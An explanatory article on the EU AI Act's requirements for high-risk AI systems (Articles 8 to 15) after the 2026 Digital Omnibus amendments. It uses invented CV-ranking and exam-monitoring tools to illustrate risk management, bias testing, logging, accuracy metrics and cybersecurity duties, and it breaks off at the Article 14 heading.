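# What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk AI systems (Articles 8 to 15)

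## Which AI systems and companies must meet Articles 8 to 15, and from when?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it began to apply later and some parts do not apply yet. The Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires disclosure for others, so that people can tell when they are talking to a chatbot, for example. It imposes no duties on most software. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to high-risk AI systems. Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements these systems must meet before anyone may sell them or put them into use in the EU. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

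*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements and changed their scope, so earlier summaries of the Act are out of date on both points.

### The product safety method

The AI Act follows the method of EU product safety law, the rules behind the CE marking on toys, lifts and gas appliances. The law sets broad requirements and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements, but does not need a government licence. Once the product is on sale, authorities may ask for the manufacturer's file, test the product and order it off the market.

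High-risk AI follows the same sequence. Article 16, which *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment before sale or first use, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and comply with the duty to register.

The AI Act's requirement that providers also protect fundamental rights is new, however. Engineers have long experience of testing whether a gas boiler leaks, but there is far less agreement on how to test whether hiring software treats applicants fairly.

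### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these two routes separately. The route affects when the requirements apply and who assesses the system.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruiters. Classification under Annex III depends on how a system is used, so a tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to draft holiday emails is not. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register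 the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as CV-ranking tools normally do.

Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

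The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component of a regulated product now qualifies only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or its failure would endanger them. In a surgical robot, software that stops the arm near an artery qualifies, but a feature that only schedules maintenance for the operator's convenience does not, unless its failure could hurt a patient.

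### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Most of Articles 8 to 15 concern the system's design and accompanying documents, for which the provider is responsible. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Providers outside the EU that sell into it have the same duties, as do those that give their systems away free of charge. The exemption for free and open-source software does not cover high-risk systems, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act.

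The deployer, for example the employer that uses the CV-ranking tool, has fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at the workplace, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

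Some deployers, mainly public bodies and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is consulting on a draft template for that assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could therefore have to meet all of Articles 8 to 15. The chatbot's original developer must then cooperate and hand over the necessary technical information, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers have an obvious reason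 to put that restriction in their terms, and the employer would then have to document a model it did not build and may know little about.

### Who assesses the system, and what a breach can cost

For most systems on the Annex III list, including CV-ranking tools, the provider makes the initial assessment of whether its system complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include employment, go through internal control without a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the way it designed and developed the system matches that documentation.

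Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission may adopt instead. If neither exists, providers must go to a notified body. That body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality management system afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

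AI in Annex I products goes through the assessment procedure its product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. For a surgical robot, the notified body that already examines the device can also examine the AI, if the authorities have checked the body's independence and its competence for the task. Notified bodies working on this basis must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.

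A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities normally supervise it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) gave part of this role to the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body. The AI Office will supervise a company that sells a CV-ranking tool built on its own general-purpose model, as well as the provider of a hiring tool inside a very large online platform. A national authority will supervise a start-up that builds a similar tool on someone else's model.

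The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99(4) (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*). The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to the banned practices. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for breaching the high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size class up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million.

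### Article 8: the yardstick for everything that follows

Article 8 sets out how to apply the other articles and adds no technical requirement of its own. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, high-risk systems must comply with all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, "taking into account their intended purpose" and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. Providers must also take into account the risk management system required by Article 9, so the risks they identify affect how much they must do under the other articles.

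The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions of use. *Article 8 Compliance with the requirements* (springlex.netlify.app) quotes the definition, which draws on the provider's instructions for use, technical documentation, promotional material and sales statements. For example, a vendor that offers its CV-ranking tool for graduate software jobs in Germany must show that the tool performs properly for those applicants, but not for nurses in Portugal. If its brochure promises good results for any job in any country, the intended purpose becomes broader and the vendor has more to prove. Providers therefore have some control over how much they must demonstrate, and a reason to describe their products narrowly.

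The state of the art in AI, by contrast, changes quickly and is outside the provider's control. Testing that a provider could defend in 2027 may look careless by 2030. The Act does not define the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. The wording suggests methods that the field has accepted rather than the latest laboratory results, but Article 8 does not specify whose acknowledgement counts. This leaves providers and inspectors a good deal of room to disagree.

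Article 8(2) covers products subject to both the AI Act and other EU product law. A maker of surgical robots, for example, may merge the testing, reporting and documentation that the AI Act requires into the procedures and files it already keeps under medical device law, but it remains responsible for full compliance with both laws. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how to do this.

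### The dates, and the exemption for systems already on the market

Articles 8 to 15 do not apply yet. As amended, Article 113 sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III)
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to (Annex I)

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators moved them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

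Many high-risk systems will remain exempt even after those dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems that were already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from then on. According to Recital 39 of the Official Journal of the European Union text (recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves), this exemption applies to the type and model rather than the individual copy. A provider that has lawfully placed a single unit on the market in time may keep selling units of the same model without extra certification. For example, a vendor that launches its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2032 without ever having met Articles 8 to 15, while a competitor that launches the same tool in January 2028 would have to comply from its first sale.

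The scope of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change, which is hard to determine for software. Recital 39 at one point makes the exemption conditional on a design that "remains unchanged", which is stricter than the article itself. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", the term that triggers a new conformity assessment. But that term refers to changes the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment, and an exempt system never had one. Presumably, a bug fix would preserve the exemption and a switch to a different underlying model would end it. Routine retraining on new data is a less clear case, and most commercial AI products change in this way several times a year. The exemption may therefore end sooner in practice than the text suggests, at least for providers that want to keep their products competitive.

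Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline ends the exemption for older systems and does not delay the requirements for new ones. For example, a new system for a benefits office that is on the Annex III list and reaches the market in 2028 must comply from the outset.

### Where product law takes over

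For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus created two further ways in which the requirements of the Act may give way to other law.

The new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. These limits take effect only once the Commission adopts delegated acts (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can veto) naming the systems, the duties and the conditions. The Commission must do this by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three, so a manufacturer may not know its final list of duties until February 2028, six months before they apply.

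Medical device makers already carry out risk management and keep extensive technical files, so a limit on the matching duties in the AI Act seems plausible. The case for equivalence looks much weaker for training data, because medical device law has no comparably detailed rules on it. Systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III, such as the CV-ranking tool, cannot benefit from such a limit.

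The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also lists the laws on cars and aircraft. Articles 8 to 15 do not apply directly to AI in products covered by Section B. For example, if a manufacturer makes factory robots that use AI to keep the arm away from workers, the Machinery Regulation will set its duties for that AI instead. The Commission must add these duties to the regulation through delegated acts, which must reflect the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those made for the AI Act.

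## What must providers do about risks, data and records?

Articles 9 to 12 require providers to manage risks, prepare data, write technical documentation and build in logging. The invented CV-ranking tool for graduate software jobs in Germany can illustrate each article. Suppose its vendor trained it on 60,000 old applications to client companies and records of whom those companies interviewed. The tool gives each new CV a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters see the highest-scoring applicants first.

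### Article 9: four steps and an order of measures

Under Article 9, the vendor must run a risk management process for the whole life of the tool and review it regularly. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The harms in question are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists four steps:

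1. **Identify** the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. The tool might rank women below equally good men, or misread foreign degrees.
2. **Estimate and evaluate** the risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Managers might, for instance, run existing staff through the tool to choose whom to make redundant.
3. **Learn from use**, by evaluating other risks that appear in data collected after sale. Clients' figures might show after a year that older graduates' scores are drifting downwards.
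4. **Adopt measures** against the risks.

Every provider must have a monitoring plan for collecting data after sale. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to hiring tools.

The vendor must take measures in a set order. Suppose it finds that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their CVs, some of whom were ill or caring for a child. It must first change the design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by removing dates from the model's inputs. If part of the effect remains, it must add controls where appropriate, such as a prompt that makes a recruiter read any CV with a gap before rejecting it. It must also give employers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train their staff. So the vendor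 cannot leave a fixable defect in place and just warn about it in the manual. The feasibility test does not mention cost, but cost may matter under Article 9(3), which covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce.

Measures can also work against each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to take this into account. For example, removing names and photographs from CVs may reduce bias, but it also makes it harder to check whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently. The vendor must also consider how much a typical recruiter knows about such software, and whether the tool is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups, such as graduates with disabilities.

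Testing must take place before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but a limit on a rate or a probability would fit this wording. For example, the vendor could specify in advance that the tool must shortlist at least 60% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider suitable, and that women's shortlisting rate must be at least 0.80 of men's. Setting the figures first stops the vendor from choosing whichever measure makes the tool look best after seeing the results, but the vendor could still set an easy target. Article 9 requires only that thresholds be appropriate to the intended purpose, so a vendor that set the ratio of women's to men's rates at 0.60 would have to defend that choice to an inspector.

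### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgment or how to measure acceptability. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own product, so it judges first, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

The European Commission's *Recital 65* page adds that providers should document and explain their choices and, "when relevant", involve experts and external stakeholders. Job applicants bear most of the risk from a hiring tool, but Article 9 does not entitle them to a say. A careful vendor would at least compare the tool with what it replaces. If recruiters working alone overlook 45 of every 100 suitable applicants and the tool overlooks 35, that is a reason to accept the tool. It is unclear whether that reason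 is sufficient, especially if most of the 35 are women.

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. A vendor cannot control an employer determined to hire only men, for example. The case is harder if forty employers buy the same tool, since an applicant whom it misjudges may then lose forty chances instead of one. The vendor could argue that this results from its market share, which no redesign will change. An inspector could answer that varying the tool somewhat between clients would help. If the vendor is right, Article 9 does not cover the risk, however serious it is, and the overall residual risk presumably excludes it too.

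### Does the duty to act cover misuse?

Article 9 appears to have a drafting gap. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against risks identified under Article 9(2)(a), which covers only use for the intended purpose. Misuse appears in Article 9(2)(b), which requires the provider to estimate and evaluate risks but does not mention measures. On a literal reading, the vendor would have to assess and record how likely managers are to use its rankings for redundancies, but would not have to act to reduce that risk.

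Article 9(5)(a) probably requires providers to address misuse risks, even though Article 9(2)(d) does not mention them. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce, through design, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 includes misuse. Article 9(5) could be read more narrowly, as governing only the choice of measures under Article 9(2)(d). But Article 9(2)(d) also omits risks discovered after sale, so on that reading providers would have to study new dangers without having to act on them, which would be odd. Under Recital 65, providers are also expected to implement mitigation measures for foreseeable misuse, though a recital is not binding. No court has ruled on the point.

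The recital exempts providers from giving the system extra training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider this. The vendor would not have to retrain its model to rank existing staff fairly. It could block bulk uploads of personnel files, and it would have to warn employers of the danger in the instructions for use.

### Article 10: where the data came from and what they measure

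Many of the possible problems with a CV-ranking tool start in its data. Article 10 applies to the data the model learns from (training data), the data developers use to tune it (validation data), and the data they set aside for an independent check before sale (testing data). For systems that involve no training, it applies only to the testing data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider's data practices must cover design choices, the origin of the data, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and whether the data are sufficient and suitable. For personal data, they must also cover the original purpose of collection. Applicants sent those 60,000 CVs to get a job, so the vendor must record that purpose and separately find a basis in data protection law for using the CVs to build a commercial product.

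Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which is probably the most important item for this tool. The vendor has treated an invitation to interview as proof that an applicant was good. If managers at the client companies preferred men, the records contain that preference, and a tool that predicts invitations accurately will reproduce it. Cleaning the data will not help, because the records are correct but measure managers' choices rather than how good the applicants were.

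The data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". The vendor cannot correct every mistake in 60,000 CVs, but it might check 1,000 by hand, find that the software misread the degree in 40 of them, fix the fault and record the errors that remain. Where relevant, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom employers will use the tool. A provider may meet these standards by combining several data sets.

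The data must also fit the place and setting where the system is used. In Germany the best university grade is 1.0, while on the usual American scale the best is 4.0 and 1.0 is close to failing. A tool trained on American CVs could therefore rank the strongest German graduates lowest.

A vendor that builds on another company's language model usually cannot inspect the data used to train it. Under the amended Article 25(4), the two companies must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. Article 10 is unclear about how far the vendor must examine the model's original training data, and a small vendor has little power to make the supplier answer questions about it.

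### Worked example: 300 men and 210 women

The provider must examine its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Suppose the vendor runs test CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women through the tool, which shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a US convention, would flag any ratio below 0.80, which here means fewer than 240 women shortlisted.

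Article 10 sets no numerical threshold, so a score of 0.70 does not automatically put the vendor in breach and 0.85 does not guarantee compliance. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from the European network of equality bodies, lists "ambiguity in thresholds" among the open challenges for its members.

The vendor still has to find out what the gap means, and it would be sensible to rule out chance first. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap this wide would appear about four times in a million tests of this size. If the vendor had instead tested only 100 men and 100 women, and the tool had shortlisted 30 of the men and 21 of the women, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in seven.

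Next, the vendor should compare how often the tool shortlists suitable men and suitable women. Suppose recruiters who have not seen the scores consider 400 of the men and 400 of the women suitable, and the tool shortlists 260 of those men but only 180 of those women. Suitable men then have a 65% chance of being shortlisted and suitable women 45%, so the fault probably lies in the tool. If the recruiters instead find only 280 of the women suitable and the tool shortlists 182 of them, the rate is 65% for both groups, and the overall gap between men and women comes mainly from the test pool. The vendor would then have to ask whether the pool is representative and whether the recruiters share the bias it is looking for.

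If the tool is at fault, Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the bias. The vendor might discover that the model gives higher scores for unbroken employment, remove that information, relabel part of the training data and test again on CVs not used in training. Perhaps the tool now shortlists 285 men and 245 women, a ratio of 0.86. The vendor would still need to explain the remaining difference. It would also have to watch for feedback, which Article 10 expressly mentions. If recruiters follow the tool's rankings and their decisions become next year's training data, the old bias can return.

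All of this belongs in the technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Here, the file should show both ratios, the threshold set beforehand, the comparison of suitable applicants, the cause, the fix and the reasons for accepting 0.86. An inspector can then challenge the vendor's reasoning even though the law sets no threshold.

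### Article 4a: using sensitive data to find bias

Comparing men and women needs no special exception, because sex is not a special category of personal data, but ethnic origin is one. To check whether the tool treats applicants of Turkish origin fairly, the vendor has to know who they are, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict between non-discrimination and data protection under Article 10(5), the exception in the original Act.

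The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10. Ordinary data protection law continues to apply, and the provider must meet six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
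- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict controls and with a record of that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
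- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The first condition may rule out real data for some tests. The vendor can make pairs of identical CVs, give one a German name and the other a Turkish name, and compare the scores without using anybody's personal data. But this only tests whether names affect the scores. If the tool marks applicants down for their school or their part-time jobs, the test won't detect it, and the vendor has a better case for asking volunteers to state their origin.

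The ban on access by others appears to prevent the vendor from giving the data to an outside auditor, whom people might trust more than the vendor. The deletion rule also complicates continuous risk management. After an update, the vendor may have to ask a new group of volunteers because it has deleted the first group's answers.

The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it, under the same conditions, to employers and other deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 of the Omnibus gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. An employer could therefore run its own check on the CV-ranking tool, though the extension expressly does not require it to. According to the recital, the exception is also meant to be available before the high-risk requirements apply,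 so that providers can start preparing.

### Article 11: what the technical file must prove

The vendor must complete its technical documentation before the first sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and allow authorities and notified bodies to check this, according to Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the consolidated text. Article 11 does not give rejected applicants access to the documentation.

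Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the CV-ranking tool, the main items are:

- the intended purpose, version, instructions for use and later changes
- the general logic, what the tool optimises for and any trade-offs the vendor made to meet the requirements
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data, and the use of anyone else's pre-trained model
- the test methods and results, the accuracy for particular groups and the reasons for choosing those metrics
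- the risk management system, cybersecurity measures, human oversight measures and monitoring plan
- the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of how the vendor met the requirements instead

The file must therefore contain reasons as well as results. A statement that the tool "optimises for candidate quality" would not be enough, because it leaves out that the tool predicts past interview invitations. For AI in a regulated product, the provider must draw up a single file covering both the AI Act and the product law.

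Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps. Companies that choose it must use a form that the Commission is to draw up, and notified bodies must accept that form. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, and the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. Small companies must still cover the same elements, so the form's usefulness will depend on how much it shortens the answers.

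### Article 12: reconstructing one rejection

Logs add to the technical file's general description of the tool by recording what it did on a particular day. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in operation.

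For most systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum that these systems must log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The system does not have to keep the input from a search that found nobody, so the logs may be of little help in investigating a failure to recognise someone.

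For hiring tools there is no such list. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes made by users, and defining who may see the logs. Suppose an applicant complains in April 2028 that the tool rejected her unfairly. The following entries would let an investigator reconstruct what happened:

| Log entry | Invented example | What the investigator can establish |
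|---|---|---|
| Application and time | No. 4417, 14 March 2028, 09:12 | When the tool scored her |
| Version and settings | Version 3.2, cut-off at 64 points | Which model and which rule applied |
| Input | Her CV as the software read it, with a seven-month gap | Whether the software misread anything |
| Output | 61 points, rank 212 of 640 | That she fell just below the cut-off |
| Recruiter's actions | CV not opened; rejected at 09:14 in a batch of 430 | Whether a person assessed her |

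The investigator could now rerun the same CV through version 3.2 with the gap removed. If the score rose to 67, the gap kept her below the cut-off. This test works only if the vendor still has a working copy of version 3.2, which Article 12 does not expressly require.

The recruiter's actions are the entry most likely to be missing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems decide together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. In this case, without the last row, the log would show an ordinary low score but not that nobody read 430 applications. Article 12 may not strictly require such an entry, because it covers only what the high-risk system itself can record, and recruiters may reject applicants in separate software that the vendor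 does not control.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers have the same six-month minimum. If the vendor and the employer both kept the logs for only six months, the record of this applicant's rejection could be gone by mid-September 2028.

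## What must a system offer the people who use it, and how well must it perform?

Articles 13 to 15 deal with the system in use. Article 13 covers the information that comes with it, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of these articles.

An invented exam tool can illustrate these requirements. A university holds its exams online and uses software that monitors each student through the webcam and microphone and flags sittings that show signs of cheating. A member of staff reviews the flags. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Its vendor is the provider and the university is the deployer.

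### Article 13: instructions for the university, not the student

The vendor must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Under the text that Eduverse reproduces, the exam tool's instructions must cover:

- the vendor's contact details and the tool's intended purpose, such as written exams that students take alone at a desk
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the university can expect, with the metrics used and anything that may lower performance, such as poor lighting
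- known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, including misuse such as failing every flagged student automatically
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups, such as students with disabilities, and the input the tool needs, such as a minimum camera resolution
- the oversight measures and, where applicable, how to interpret a flag and what the tool can provide to explain it
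- any changes the vendor has already planned, the hardware needed, the tool's expected lifetime and its maintenance
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read the logs

The vendor owes all this to the university. Article 13 gives a student accused of cheating no right to see the instructions, even the part on how often flags are wrong. Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. But the university can only pass on what it knows, so poor instructions also limit what the student can find out.

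Article 13 also requires the system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This may call for an explainable model, meaning one whose reasoning people can follow, or only for adequate information. The text mostly supports the second reading. It requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and the instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some systems will lack it.

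However, the duty concerns how the provider designs the system, so a good manual cannot make up for an output that nobody can interpret. Suppose the exam tool reports only "suspicion score: 87". The reviewer cannot tell what happened or what to check. If the tool instead shows a 20-second clip and the note "second voice at 14:32", she can listen and decide. That would probably be transparent enough, even though nobody can say exactly how the model recognised the voice. A tool that flags a general "pattern of behaviour" is harder to defend, because the reviewer has nothing to verify.

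### Article 15: why 95% accuracy can mean 16%

High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions. Suppose students sit 10,000 exams and cheat in 100 of them, and a cheating-detection tool flags 95% of those 100 exams and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The tool therefore flags 95 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest students, so only 16% of its 590 flags are right. It is still 95% accurate in the usual statistical sense, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 sittings correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate by the same measure.

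*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an app for detecting melanoma, a rare skin cancer. The paper points out that "accuracy" in the Act does not mean this statistic. The Commission's request for technical standards defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. Providers therefore have to decide how to measure that capability, and the paper identifies four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough.

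The first two choices can determine which product looks best. Suppose the vendor can also run the tool at a stricter setting, which needs stronger evidence before it flags a student:

| | Original setting | Stricter setting | Tool that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught, out of 100 | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Honest students flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 99 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 16% | 45% | no flags |
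| Share of all sittings classified correctly (accuracy) | 95.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Average of the success rates for cheats and for honest students (balanced accuracy) | 95.0% | 89.5% | 50.0% |

The useless tool scores best on accuracy, the original setting on balanced accuracy, and the stricter setting on precision. Moving to the stricter setting misses 15 more cheats but wrongly flags 396 fewer honest students. A vendor that keeps the original setting is in effect treating one missed cheat as at least as bad as 26 false flags. The vendor may have reasons for this, perhaps because a reviewer checks every flag, but it cannot justify the choice with statistics alone. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that providers report metrics separately and document such value judgments, because a combined score makes those judgments hard for an inspector to find.

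The third choice is the test data. If the vendor tests the same tool on 500 staged cheats and 500 honest sittings, 95% of the flags will be right, because half the people in the test are cheating instead of one in a hundred. The university needs to know what share of flags will be right at its own rate of cheating.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 500 of the honest students have a condition that makes them look away from the screen, and the tool flags 150 of them, or 30%. If it flags 345 of the other 9,400, or just under 4%, the overall rate is still 5%. If the test data included only 20 students with the condition and the tool flagged six, the true rate for that group could plausibly lie between 12% and 54%, so the vendor would need to test more of them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also warn about combinations of characteristics. A test set can contain the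 right share of women and the right share of each ethnic group but too few women from one of those groups.

The last choice is the threshold for acceptable performance, which Article 9 requires providers to set before testing. A vendor that compares the tool with human invigilators must decide whether to use the average invigilator or the best one, and whether the tool has to win on every metric. The threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. A precision of 16% might be tolerable if a flag only leads someone to watch a clip, but it would be indefensible if a flag automatically failed the candidate. The Act sets no minimum precision for either case.

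### Robustness: faults and feedback loops

Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through backups or fail-safe plans. For example, if a student's connection drops for 40 seconds, the exam tool should record a gap and not treat the missing video as evidence that she left the room.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate feedback loops like the one described for the CV-ranking tool, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. Suppose the exam tool learns from the flags that reviewers confirm. If they confirm all 95 correct flags and 100 of the 495 wrong ones, more than half of the students labelled as cheats in the new training data will be honest. The tool will then learn to flag more students like them. The vendor could reduce this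 risk by training only on cases that a second reviewer has also judged to be cheating without seeing the flag.

### Cybersecurity: the named attacks and the Cyber Resilience Act

The system must also resist unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several attacks specific to AI:

- Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data, for example by slipping in recordings of cheats labelled as honest.
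- Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component, such as a face-tracking model that the vendor downloads and builds on.
- Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model fail, such as a patterned phone case that it does not recognise as a phone.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay private, such as the faces of students in the training data.

The article adds "model flaws" to this list without defining them.

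Some providers can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through another law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products and the remote data processing they depend on. Under Article 12 of that law, a high-risk AI system it covers counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity under that law demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

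Because of the third condition, the shortcut saves less work than it seems to. A vendor that encrypts its data and issues prompt security updates, but has never considered data poisoning, would struggle to demonstrate the required level of protection. The shortcut also does not cover accuracy or robustness. The European Union used the Omnibus to repeat the rule in the AI Act, as Article 42(3), so that it would be easier to find. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk requirements start to apply to exam tools.

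### Article 14: five abilities for the person reviewing 590 flags

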